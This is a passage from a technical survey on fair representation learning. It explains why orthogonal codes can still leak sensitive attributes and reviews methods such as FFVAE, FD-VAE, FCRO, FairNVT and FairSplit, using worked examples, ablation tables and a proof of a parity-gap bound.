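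In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) found no such benefit in a larger test. They compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets, tuned each separately, and ranked them by the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups. The two-code method had an average rank of 5.71 and ordinary training 5.64, where lower is better. When ranked by AUC for the worst-served group, the two-code method was slightly ahead, at 4.79 to 5.12. No algorithm beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on any main measure. Zong and colleagues suggest that such methods mainly remove misleading correlations, while real medical data also have wrong labels and groups with too few patients. The method may have helped in Deng and colleagues' test because they had deliberately strengthened the correlation between group and disease.

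## Does orthogonality mean that nothing leaks?

Orthogonality alone does not stop the target code from revealing the sensitive attribute. Even when vectors are at right angles, some codes can be more common in one group than in another, and leakage depends on that difference. Researchers also use "orthogonal" for conditions of very different strength: right angles between two averages, right angles between each individual's codes, or full statistical independence.

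### Five conditions that share a name

The weakest condition is that the target code $Z_T$ and the sensitive code $Z_S$ have orthogonal means, which is to say that the inner product of their average vectors is zero. Each person's target and sensitive codes can still be related in any way.

A second condition applies to each input separately. The cosine of two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is zero when they are at right angles. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to reduce the squared cosine between each input's target and sensitive codes. A zero cosine prevents the two codes from being the same vector, but one can still be the other rotated by a quarter turn. If the target code is $(a, b)$ and the sensitive code is $(-b, a)$, their inner product is $-ab + ab = 0$, yet each code can be computed from the other.

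Orthogonal subspaces are a stronger geometric condition. A classifier that uses only the target subspace is unaffected by changes within the sensitive subspace. But padding any two codes with zeros can satisfy this condition, whatever information they contain. For example, a network could encode gender in both codes and pad them to $(Z_T, 0)$ and $(0, Z_S)$, and their subspaces would still be orthogonal.

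The other two conditions are statistical. Zero covariance with $S$ means no coordinate of the target code tends to rise or fall with the attribute. When $S$ has two values, this is equivalent to both groups having the same average code. Independence requires the whole distribution of codes to be the same in both groups.

| Condition | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal means | Average codes that point in similar directions | Any relationship between individual codes |
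| Zero cosine for every input | The same vector in both codes | The same information in rotated form |
| Orthogonal subspaces | Predictions that respond to changes in the sensitive subspace | The same information in both subspaces |
| Zero covariance with $S$ | Different average codes in the two groups | Differences in spread or shape |
| Independence from $S$ | Any recovery of $S$ from the target code | Unequal error rates between groups |

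Orthogonal subspaces imply a zero cosine for every input and also orthogonal means. Independence implies zero covariance. No implication runs between the geometric conditions and the statistical ones, in either direction. The closest link is an identity for the average inner product:

$$E[Z_T \cdot Z_S] = E[Z_T] \cdot E[Z_S] + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(Z_{T,i}, Z_{S,i})$$

If every cosine is zero and the means are orthogonal, the sum on the right must be zero. That sum includes only covariances between matching coordinates, and positive ones can cancel negative ones.

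Independence between the codes $Z_T$ and $Z_S$ guarantees that $Z_T$ is independent of $S$ only if $Z_S$ captures $S$ completely. For example, a sensitive code that is the same for everyone is independent of every target code, even one that records gender.

### Right angles with a correlation

Let $u$ and $s$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The system should predict $u$, and $s$ is the sensitive attribute. Put $u + 0.5s$ on the horizontal axis as the target coordinate and $s$ on the vertical axis as the sensitive coordinate. The axes are at right angles, but the target coordinate has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5 with $s$, so their correlation is

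$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 1}} \approx 0.45$$

The target coordinate has four possible values, and each of them reveals $s$:

| $u$ | $s$ | Target coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $1.5$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $0.5$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-0.5$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1.5$ |

Whether the leak does harm depends on the classifier. A lender who approves everyone above 0 predicts $u$ perfectly and approves half of each group. A lender with less money might approve only people above 1, which would include half of the group with $s = +1$ and nobody from the other group.

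*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does not account for this possibility. It compares directions that stand for concepts inside a network, and treats a cosine near zero as a sign of "orthogonality and independence". The two axes in the example would meet this criterion, since their cosine is exactly zero.

### No correlation, and still a complete leak

Suppose that a coordinate is $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability when $s = 1$, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability when $s = -1$. Its average is zero in both groups, so its covariance with $s$ is zero. But $s$ can still be recovered from the coordinate's square, which is 4 when $s = 1$ and 1 when $s = -1$.

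*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses the fact that zero covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower loss, such as squared error, than a constant guess. A logistic regression trained on this coordinate would give it a weight of zero. But if the groups are equally large, guessing $s = 1$ whenever the coordinate is above 1.5 will be right 75% of the time.

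The same limit applies to the fairness guarantee that Shkabrii and colleagues prove for linear classifiers. The guarantee bounds the difference between the groups' average scores, using a version of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) that measures only covariance. In the example, both averages are zero, yet a cut-off of 1.5 selects half of one group and none of the other. They train with a different version of HSIC, which is zero only under independence.

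This can happen in trained networks too. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) describes a network trained to compress data into uncorrelated variables and reconstruct the data from them. On test data from polynomials with random coefficients, one learned variable was almost uncorrelated with the coefficients, but leaving it out made the reconstruction much worse.

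Zero covariance guarantees independence in some special cases, such as when the coordinate and the attribute each have only two values, or when the codes of both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. It also guarantees that two codes are independent if they are jointly normal. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) defends a penalty on the cosine between two averaged vectors by arguing that zero covariance between the codes makes their mutual information zero. This is true for jointly normal codes, but a zero cosine between the averaged vectors does not make the covariance zero.

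### Why moving the means removes nothing

Sarhan and colleagues write that their prior means, $[1, 0]$ for the target code and $[0, 1]$ for the sensitive code, implicitly make the network project the codes into orthogonal subspaces. But moving the mean of a code removes no information from it. Suppose a classifier computes $w \cdot z + b$ and every code then moves by $m$. The classifier can give the same answers as before if its bias changes from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$:

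$$w \cdot (z + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot z + b$$

A probe trained on the moved codes can learn the same correction. The penalty for differing from the prior also stays the same, because it depends only on the code's spread and its distance from the prior mean. So if each code had its own classifiers, training with means of $[1, 0]$ and $[0, 1]$ would be equivalent to training with both means at $[0, 0]$, apart from the effects of starting values and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

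The shift can matter in this method because the same sensitive classifier takes both codes as input, and a single bias cannot undo two different shifts. Only the difference between the two means matters, because it helps the sensitive classifier distinguish the codes. Given one random draw from either prior, the best possible guess about its source is right 76% of the time. Adding $[1, 0]$ to both means gives $[2, 0]$ and $[1, 1]$, which are 45 degrees apart, but the classifiers can undo this common shift by adjusting their biases, and training would proceed as before, so the angle between the means is irrelevant.

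As noted earlier, that ability can hide a leak. For an exact case, leave out the random sampling and build the two codes from the $u$ and $s$ of the first example:

$$Z_T = \left[\,1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u + 0.5s),\; 0\,\right] \qquad Z_S = \left[\,0,\; 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s\,\right]$$

Their averages are $[1, 0]$ and $[0, 1]$, and the codes lie in orthogonal subspaces. The target classifier can recover $u$ by checking whether the first number exceeds 1. The sensitive classifier can recover $s$ from $Z_S$ by checking whether the second number exceeds 1, and it can answer 50/50 whenever the second number is 0. The target, sensitive and entropy losses can all be arbitrarily close to zero even though the first number of the target code reveals $s$ completely. A separate classifier trained on $Z_T$, like the one in Roy and Boddeti's method, would detect the leak.

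### Right angles before and after whitening

Angles between directions depend on the scale of each coordinate and on the correlations between coordinates. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Directions that are perpendicular before whitening may not be perpendicular afterward, and vice versa.

In the first example, the four possible pairs of target and sensitive coordinates, $(1.5, 1)$, $(0.5, -1)$, $(-0.5, 1)$ and $(-1.5, -1)$, are the corners of a parallelogram. Changing $u$ moves a point along $(1, 0)$ and changing $s$ moves it along $(0.5, 1)$, so the two directions of change are 63 degrees apart. Subtracting half the second coordinate from the first whitens the points and gives $(u, s)$. The parallelogram becomes a square and the two directions of change become perpendicular, but the original axes, which were perpendicular,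 are now 117 degrees apart. Other whitening transformations would rotate or reflect the square without changing these angles.

If two linear classifiers take whitened data as input, the inner product of their weight vectors equals the covariance of their scores, so orthogonal weight vectors produce uncorrelated scores. This is not guaranteed without whitening. Holsteg and colleagues point out that a standard method for removing a sensitive direction from a finished representation leaves the target direction untouched only if the two directions are orthogonal after whitening.

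*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) uses whitened angles to audit models that process speech. The test recordings combine 120 texts with 24 synthetic voices that differ in gender, age and accent, and with ten speaking styles. The audit measures the eight principal angles between an eight-dimensional subspace for meaning and another for voice. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is found the same way among the directions at right angles to those already chosen. "Peak leakage" is the cosine of the smallest angle, and "aggregate leakage" is the average of all eight squared cosines. Both are worth reporting because if the subspaces shared one direction and were otherwise at right angles, aggregate leakage would be only 0.125 while peak leakage would be 1.

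Whitening does not help with the second example. The coordinate there is already uncorrelated with $s$, so whitening only rescales it, and its size still reveals the attribute.

### A statistical definition of orthogonality

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, drop angles from the definition. They start from linear classifiers, which are orthogonal when their weight vectors have an inner product of zero. A nonlinear classifier has no single weight vector, so they define orthogonality for variables instead. Two variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are orthogonal with respect to a label $Y$ if they meet two requirements:

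- A smooth, invertible function turns the pair $(Z_1, Z_2)$ into the input, so together they preserve everything in it.
- $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent among inputs with the same $Y$.

Their example is the object and the background in a photograph. Any smooth, invertible recoding of either variable, including whitening, leaves the two orthogonal in this sense.

For fairness, $Z_1$ is the sensitive attribute, and the aim is a classifier that uses only $Z_2$. Xu and colleagues obtain it without finding $Z_2$. They take an ordinary classifier, which gives label $i$ a probability $p_i(x)$, and a deliberately unfair one, which knows only the person's group and gives the group's base rate $r_i(x)$. The new probability is proportional to

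$$P(Y = i)\,\frac{p_i(x)}{r_i(x)}$$

and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the loan example from the first section, 60% of group A and 20% of group B repay, or 40% overall. An applicant from A with a 60% chance of repaying gets an adjusted score of 40%, and an applicant from B with the same chance gets 80%. The method thus needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. It also treats people with equal estimated risk differently, which Corbett-Davies and Goel oppose.

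Xu and colleagues prove that the adjusted classifier satisfies equalized odds if a variable orthogonal to the sensitive attribute exists. The classifier does not generally satisfy demographic parity, because its predictions are independent of the sensitive attribute only among people with the same label.

Such a variable may not exist. In the earlier example of unequal risk, the chances of repaying were 90% or 30% in group A and 60% or 10% in group B. The formula changes 90% and 60% to 80%, 30% to 16%, and 10% to 23%. A lender with a cut-off of 50% would approve the same people as before, so the true-positive rates would stay unequal. No orthogonal variable exists here because the share of repayers who had the higher chance differs between the groups.

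In the experiments, the adjustment also left gaps between groups. On the Adult income data, with gender as the attribute, it reduced the equalized-odds distance (a measure of the groups' difference in error rates) from 0.20 to 0.12, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. The adversarial method of Madras and colleagues did better on both, with a distance of 0.07 and an accuracy of 84.0%. On the German credit data, with age as the attribute, the adjustment reduced the distance from 0.33 to 0.18, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The adjustment's main advantage is that it works on an existing classifier without retraining. The proof assumes exact probabilities, which a classifier trained on limited data can only approximate.

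Xu and colleagues also show that a penalty based on right angles can favor the wrong classifier. Some researchers try to make two classifiers use different features by penalizing the cosine between their gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input raises each output fastest. In the counterexample, the first classifier uses three hidden numbers. The second uses two others, which are independent of those three given the label, so it is orthogonal to the first by their definition. The third uses two of the first classifier's numbers and predicts the label as well as the second does. With the values they choose, the cosine between the first and second classifiers' gradients is 0.25, while the cosine between the first and third classifiers' gradients is zero. The penalty is therefore lower for the third classifier, even though it reuses information from the first.

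### What right angles are good for

A geometric penalty takes little computation. For a batch of 256 inputs, the squared-cosine loss needs 256 inner products, whereas HSIC compares all 65,536 ordered pairs and an adversarial method has to train a second network. The penalty also adds no adversary that could keep training from converging, although the entropy loss that Sarhan and colleagues add still gives the encoder and the sensitive classifier partly opposing objectives.

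Tang and colleagues use the cosine loss alongside a statistical one because their target and sensitive branches start from the same pretrained network, so the two codes may contain similar information at first. The cosine loss pushes the codes apart, and the statistical loss, an HSIC term, reduces the dependence between the target code and the attribute.

A second subspace also provides a place to store sensitive information. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, with attractiveness labels as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. Penalizing dependence on gender across the whole representation reduced the gap to 26.6. Setting aside some coordinates that the classifier could not use reduced it to 22.2, and training those coordinates to hold gender information reduced it to 18.3. The three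 fairer versions predicted the target about equally well, but somewhat worse than the version with ordinary training.

The dependence penalty accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the separate space accounts for the rest. Part of the separate space's contribution may come from compression, since the part of the representation used by the classifier also shrank from 512 coordinates to 334. Shkabrii and colleagues do not treat the split as a guarantee of independence, and a nonlinear probe could still recover the attribute from the part used for prediction.

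Orthogonality may also help to identify the separate factors behind the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) studies models that generate data from hidden factors, in which small changes to different factors move the output in orthogonal directions. It proves that these factors can be identified, up to standard ambiguities, even when they are statistically dependent. That dependence remains a problem for fairness. In a segregated city, a network might correctly separate neighborhood from race, but the neighborhood factor would still reveal much about a person's race.

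## How have later training methods built the separation?

The two-code network of Sarhan and colleagues handles one sensitive attribute, fixes the size of each code in advance, and has no place for features that both help predict the target and reveal the attribute. Other designs have addressed these problems one by one. The earlier ones are mostly meant to separate the parts of a code from each other, while the two most recent also penalize statistical dependence between the target part and the attribute.

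### One coordinate per attribute

A bank may need to protect gender in one task, age in another, and combinations of the two in a third. Most methods fix the sensitive attribute before training, so each new requirement needs a new encoder. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces FFVAE, an encoder that users can adapt after training. Its code has a block of ordinary coordinates, $z$, and a block, $b$, with one coordinate for each sensitive attribute. To protect gender, the user deletes the gender coordinate or replaces it with noise, then trains a classifier on the result. To protect combinations of gender and age, the user deletes both coordinates.

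This works only if each coordinate in $b$ captures its own attribute $a_j$ and all the parts of the code are independent of one another. FFVAE is a variational autoencoder, and its training maximizes

$$E[\log p(x \mid z,b) + \alpha \log p(a \mid b)] - \gamma\, KL\Big(q(z,b) \,\Big\|\, q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - KL\big(q(z,b \mid x) \,\|\, p(z,b)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input, and the second rewards predicting each attribute from its own coordinate. The last term is the usual penalty for departing from a fixed prior. The term with weight $\gamma$ is the total correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent. To estimate it, the program shuffles the parts within a batch, so that one person's gender coordinate is paired with another person's $z$. It then trains a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and trains the encoder to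 make the two indistinguishable.

Independence between pairs of parts would not be enough to protect combinations of sensitive attributes. Suppose that gender and age group are unrelated and evenly split, and that $z$ records only whether someone is a young woman or an old man. Then $z$ is independent of gender and of age group, taken separately. A lender who approves exactly those people will approve half of all women and half of all men, but every young woman and no old woman. The total correlation penalizes such a code because it measures dependence among all the parts jointly.

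FFVAE needs the sensitive attributes during training but not when encoding new people, and its encoder never uses the target label. Creager and colleagues first tested it on synthetic images of shapes, where shape was correlated with horizontal position. When a classifier predicted position, deleting the shape coordinate removed almost all of the parity gap and barely reduced accuracy. Autoencoders that separated the factors without attribute labels reduced the gap by at most about five points.

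The results on real data were weaker. One dataset described 1,994 neighborhoods, with violent crime as the target and three sensitive attributes, including the share of Black residents. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other autoencoders, but not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, the target was heavy makeup. Neither FFVAE nor the unlabeled autoencoder it was compared with performed better overall, and for some subgroups FFVAE had no setting with a low parity gap.

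The difficulty arises partly because FFVAE's requirements conflict when the attributes are correlated. If one coordinate reveals gender completely and another reveals age completely, the two coordinates must be at least as dependent as gender and age are. Creager and colleagues point out that research on disentanglement offers little guidance for this case. Random noise in the code also seems to have helped narrow the parity gaps on CelebA. Classifiers trained on the average code for each photograph, without the random draw, were more accurate but had much larger gaps.

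### A third part for what target and attribute share

A similar conflict arises between the target and the attribute. In CelebA, women are more often labeled attractive than men, so a feature such as makeup helps to predict both attractiveness and gender. If FFVAE puts this feature in the target part $z$, that part leaks gender, but if FFVAE puts it in the sensitive part $b$, the classifier loses it. Park, Hwang and colleagues tested FFVAE in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (2021). They found that its sensitive part predicted attractiveness with 67.4% accuracy, against 62.2% for the other part. However, they had given each part 30 coordinates, which left far more room for target information in the sensitive part than a single coordinate would.

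Their own model, FD-VAE, has three parts of 20 coordinates each, for the target, the sensitive attribute, and the information they share. Classifiers train the target part to predict attractiveness and the sensitive part to predict gender. Adversarial classifiers push gender out of the target part and attractiveness out of the sensitive part. This pushes shared information out of both parts, but the decoder needs it to rebuild the photograph, so it should collect in the third part.

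A second stage of training filters this third, shared part. It freezes the encoder, discards the sensitive part, and passes the shared part through a single new layer. That layer learns to help predict attractiveness while keeping an adversary from predicting gender. The program adds the layer's output to the target part, coordinate by coordinate, and the final classifier uses the sum.

Park and colleagues added these components one at a time, starting from FFVAE. In the table, the error-rate gap is the average of the differences between women and men in true-positive rate and true-negative rate. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

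| Version | True-positive gap | Error-rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.2 |
| With the new classifiers and adversaries, two parts | 3.4 | 5.7 | 64.1 |
| With a shared part, discarded before prediction | 1.8 | 2.1 | 60.3 |
| With the shared part used as it is | 19.8 | 20.8 | 67.1 |
| With the shared part filtered (FD-VAE) | 1.3 | 4.9 | 64.1 |

The filter is necessary, since using the shared part without it brings back all the unfairness. The case for a third part is weaker, because the version with two parts is exactly as accurate as the full model and its gaps are only one or two points larger. That difference may be due to chance, since Park and colleagues report only the fairest result they found for each method and don't report variation between runs. Most of the improvement over FFVAE comes from the classifiers and adversaries.

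The average also obscures a gap in FD-VAE's true-negative rates, which are 55.8% for women and 64.4% for men, although its true-positive rates are almost equal. Making the classifier fairer reduced its accuracy considerably, since a plain autoencoder reached 70.6%. On UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, the task was to distinguish people under 35 from older people. FD-VAE reduced the error-rate gap from the plain autoencoder's 29.8 points to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.1%. Random guessing would score 50% on the balanced test set, and a classifier that can hardly distinguish the target classes can easily have similar error rates for both groups.

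### Several attributes in one small subspace

When every sensitive attribute has its own subspace, each added attribute leaves less room for the target. FCRO, a method Deng and colleagues developed for chest X-rays, avoids this by training one sensitive encoder for race, sex and age together. This encoder turns each X-ray into 128 numbers. The method then freezes it and trains a separate target encoder.

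A singular value decomposition of the sensitive codes then finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the codes' variation lies along each. Deng and colleagues keep the top three, which capture more than 95% of the variation. The other 125 dimensions are free for the target, and adding a fourth attribute would not necessarily take any of them away. If $U$ is the matrix whose columns are the three directions, the first constraint on the target codes $z_i$ is the loss

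$$L_{col} = \sum_i \frac{\|U^\top z_i\|^2}{\|z_i\|^2}$$

Each patient contributes the squared cosine of the angle between the target code and the three-dimensional sensitive space. This is 0 if the code is perpendicular to that space and 1 if it lies inside it.

The method's other constraint compares features across patients. Let $t_i$ be the list of values that target feature $i$ takes over all patients, and $a_j$ the same list for sensitive feature $j$, both after centering. With $d = 128$ features in each code, the loss is

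$$L_{row} = \frac{1}{d^2} \sum_{i,j} (t_i \cdot a_j)^2$$

The names refer to a matrix with one column per patient and one row per feature, where the first loss applies to the columns and the second to the rows.

The coordinates of the two encoders may not line up, as noted earlier, so the target encoder could record a patient's sex along any of the other 125 directions without raising the column loss. The row constraint doesn't have this problem, because both encoders process data from the same patients. If centering means subtracting each feature's average over patients, the inner products are proportional to covariances, and a loss of zero rules out any linear relation between the two codes.

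The published formula, however, subtracts each patient's own average over the 128 features. If all 128 numbers in the target code are 1 for women and 0 for men, this subtraction leaves only zeros, so the row loss is zero although the code reveals sex completely. The formula may contain an error that the implementation does not share, but as written it does not measure covariance.

In the experiment described earlier, FCRO more than halved the largest error-rate difference between subgroups and lowered the AUC by only 0.005. Measured for one attribute at a time, the difference fell from 14.2 to 2.4 points for sex, from 5.5 to 3.3 for race and from 3.8 to 1.9 for age. An adversarial method did slightly better for race, at 2.7. Removing FCRO's column constraint increased the subgroup difference by 2.4 points, and removing its row constraint increased it by 1.8. The column constraint helped in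 practice, although its geometry doesn't clearly explain why. This may be because the two encoders, which share an architecture, ended up with partly matching coordinates, but Deng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Two methods from 2026 include the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) in their training. HSIC measures whether people with similar codes also tend to belong to the same group. For a batch of $n$ people, the program fills in two tables with one entry for every pair. The first records how similar their codes are, usually with a Gaussian kernel:

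$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical codes have a similarity of 1, and codes much farther apart than the bandwidth $\sigma$ have a similarity near 0. The entry $L_{ij}$ in the other table is 1 if the two people belong to the same group and 0 if they don't. The program shifts the entries of each table so that every row and column averages zero, then multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

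$$HSIC = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2} \sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\, \tilde L_{ij}$$

The previous section described a coordinate that is $\pm 2$ in one group and $\pm 1$ in the other, so that it has no covariance with the attribute but still reveals it. With $\sigma = 1$, two random members of the first group have an average similarity of 0.50, and two members of the second group 0.57. Two people from different groups have an average similarity of only 0.31. When the groups are equally large, HSIC in a large sample comes to

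$$\frac{0.50 + 0.57 - 2 \times 0.31}{8} \approx 0.056$$

so it detects the leak. (The numerator is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, the penalty that Louizos and colleagues used.) If the similarity of two codes were simply their inner product, known as a linear kernel, all three averages would be zero and so would HSIC. With a linear kernel HSIC is just a sum of squared covariances.

With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent. But training never reaches exactly zero, and the meaning of a small positive value depends on the kernel. Shkabrii and colleagues trained their method on CelebA with several kernels and the same penalty weight. With a Gaussian kernel, the parity gap was 24.7 points at a bandwidth of 2, 18.3 at 5 and 20.8 at 10. With a Laplacian kernel, for which HSIC is also zero only under independence, the gap was 35.4 points.

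### FairNVT: angle, dependence, noise and parity

FairNVT, which Tang and colleagues published in April 2026, freezes a large pretrained vision transformer, a standard type of image network, and inserts two sets of small trainable layers called adapters. One set produces the target code $e_t$ and the other produces the sensitive code $e_s$. In their example, the trainable parts have 5.4 million parameters, about 6% of the size of the frozen network.

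The training loss combines four goals. Two classifiers learn to predict the target and the sensitive attribute, each from its own branch. A separation term adds the squared cosine between the two codes to the HSIC between the target code and the attribute. Finally, a parity loss acts on the predictions themselves. If $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label in the two groups, it is

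$$L_{dp} = |\bar p_A - \bar p_B|$$

Unlike the other designs in this section, FairNVT gives the classifier the sensitive code, but adds heavy noise to it first. FairNVT shrinks any sensitive code longer than a limit $C$ to that length, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to each coordinate. It joins the noisy code to the target code and passes both to the classifier, during training and in use.

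With $\sigma = 5$, the noise hides the attribute well. Even if the codes of women and men lay at opposite points, each at distance $C$ from the origin, the best guess from a single noisy code would be right only 58% of the time. In an experiment with smiling as the target, a probe predicted gender with 51.7% accuracy from the noisy code, compared with 99.0% from the clean one. But the noise is different each time, so anyone who can request a person's code repeatedly can average the results and cancel most of it. With 50 noisy codes, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 92%, and Tang and colleagues measured 92.5% for the averaged sensitive code joined to the target code.

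The protection is also weaker than it looks against someone with a single copy. A probe scored 68.3% on the target code alone but only 52.1% on the joined code, and Tang and colleagues use the second score as their main measure of leakage. The joined code contains the target code unchanged, so a probe could score at least 68.3% by using only that half. The information is therefore still there, and the score dropped because the extra 768 noisy numbers made the probe harder to train.

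An ablation on the same task shows which components reduce the parity gap. Every row comes from a single run.

| Parity loss | Cosine and HSIC | Noise | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | 93.1 | 14.1 | 98.9 |
| | yes | yes | 93.2 | 14.5 | 52.9 |
| yes | | | 92.7 | 8.6 | 98.9 |
| yes | | yes | 92.8 | 9.8 | 53.0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 93.1 | 9.1 | 52.1 |

The parity loss accounts for essentially all of the reduction in the gap. Separating the codes and adding noise without the parity loss left the gap unchanged, and the parity loss alone gave the smallest gap in the table. As the weight of the separation term rose from 0 to 1, the gap varied between 9.1 and 10.4 points with no clear trend. Raising the weight of the parity loss to 1 cut the gap to 5.7 points and lowered accuracy by one point.

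FairNVT compared best with other methods when the target was smiling. Its gap was 9.1 points, against 13.6 for the next best method, and its accuracy was equal or higher. It compared less well when the target was a big nose and the sensitive attribute was age. In that case it reduced the gap from 30.8 to 22.9 points, while a competing method reached 16.1 with almost the same accuracy.

### FairSplit: learning where to divide

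In all the designs so far, an engineer decides how large each part should be. FairSplit, which Shkabrii and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from an ordinary representation $z$ and learns which coordinates belong in each part. A mask $b$ assigns each coordinate a 1 or a 0. Multiplying $z$ by the mask, coordinate by coordinate, gives the Fair Space, $z_f = b \odot z$, which is all the classifier receives. The remaining coordinates form the Sensitive Space, $z_s = (1-b) \odot z$. The two spaces share no coordinates, so they are exactly orthogonal from the start and the method needs no penalty on angles.

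Training begins with 50 steps of ordinary classification, because Shkabrii and colleagues found that fairness penalties work better on a network that has already learned the task. After that, each step has two halves. In the first half the mask stays fixed while the program updates the network. It encodes a batch and updates a running average of the representations in each target class $k$, called the class centroid $\mu_k$, and in each sensitive group $g$, the group centroid $\nu_g$. The compression loss then pulls people toward these averages:

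$$L_{comp} = \lambda_f \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \|b \odot (z_i - \mu_k)\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_g \sum_{i \in g} \|(1-b) \odot (z_i - \nu_g)\|^2$$

In the Fair Space, people with the same target label move closer together. In the Sensitive Space, members of the same group do.

Compression does not make the Fair Space independent of the attribute, so a second loss lowers HSIC there and raises it in the Sensitive Space:

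$$L_{reg} = \rho_f\, HSIC(z_f, S) - \rho_s\, HSIC(z_s, S)$$

The program adds the usual classification loss and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

In the other half of the step, the network stays fixed and the program updates the mask. Gradient descent cannot adjust a number that must be 0 or 1, so the method temporarily allows any value in between. For coordinate $j$, let $V_j^{(y)}$ be the variation that remains within target classes and $V_j^{(s)}$ the variation that remains within sensitive groups. With equal weights, the compression loss for this coordinate is

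$$b_j^2\, V_j^{(y)} + (1-b_j)^2\, V_j^{(s)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum directly:

$$b_j = \frac{V_j^{(s)}}{V_j^{(y)} + V_j^{(s)}}$$

The program averages this value over many batches and rounds it to 0 or 1.

A coordinate thus goes to the Fair Space if the target explains more of its variation than the attribute does, even if it still depends on the attribute. Suppose a coordinate's total variation is 10, and the target explains 4 of it and gender explains 3. Then $V^{(y)} = 6$, $V^{(s)} = 7$, and $b = 7/13 \approx 0.54$. The coordinate joins the Fair Space although gender explains 30% of its variation, and only the HSIC penalty can remove that dependence.

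### Which parts of FairSplit matter

The CelebA ablation from the previous section confirms how much depends on the penalty. Shkabrii and colleagues measure performance by average precision, which is high when people with a positive label score higher than people without one. The table gives averages over five runs, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Version | Parity gap | Average precision | Coordinates used |
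|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 512 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole representation | 26.6 | 80.7 | 512 |
| With the mask | 22.2 | 80.1 | 391 |
| Full method | 18.3 | 80.4 | 334 |
| Full method without the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space | 51.7 | 82.9 | 25 |

The HSIC penalty accounts for nearly all of the drop in average precision. The mask and the Sensitive Space improve fairness further with almost no additional drop, which is the best evidence in this section that giving the attribute a separate place is useful. The two losses on the Sensitive Space seem to work together. The gap was 20.1 with only the compression loss and 21.4 with only the HSIC reward, though these differences are close to the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of one to three points. The same order appeared on UTKFace, with age as the target and race as the attribute, where the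 gap fell from 27.9 points to 17.8 with the penalty, 15.3 with the mask and 12.6 with the full method.

Making the target subspace small does not by itself make it fair. In the last row, where the penalty was removed, the mask shrank the Fair Space to 25 coordinates on average, but the parity gap was almost as large as with ordinary training. These results varied widely, and in one of the five runs the classifier made the same prediction for everyone. Similarly, in an experiment on the Adult income data, shrinking an ordinary network's representation from 512 numbers to 32 left its parity gap at between 17 and 20 points.

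### The bound on the parity gap

The previous section mentioned the guarantee that Shkabrii and colleagues prove for linear classifiers. If $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the average scores of any two groups, then

$$\Delta \le c\, B \sqrt{K d_f}\, \sqrt{HSIC(z_f, S)}$$

where $K$ is the number of target classes, $d_f$ the number of coordinates in the Fair Space, and $B$ the size of the classifier's largest weight. HSIC here uses linear kernels. The constant $c$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ divided by the smallest group's share of the population, so the bound is weakest when one group is rare.

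The proof is short for two groups with shares $p_A$ and $p_B$. The covariance between the scores and membership of a group depends only on the group's share and on how far its average score is from the overall average. Adding up the squared covariances gives

$$HSIC(\text{scores}, S) = 2\, p_A^2\, p_B^2\, \Delta^2$$

so a low HSIC for the scores means a small gap. The scores are a matrix of weights $W$ multiplied by $z_f$, so their covariances with the attribute are $W$ multiplied by those of $z_f$. Write $\|W\|$ for the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A standard inequality for matrices then gives

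$$\sqrt{HSIC(\text{scores}, S)} \le \|W\| \sqrt{HSIC(z_f, S)}$$

Finally, the classifier has $K d_f$ weights, none larger than $B$, so $\|W\|$ is at most $B\sqrt{K d_f}$. With more than two groups, only the first step becomes more complicated.

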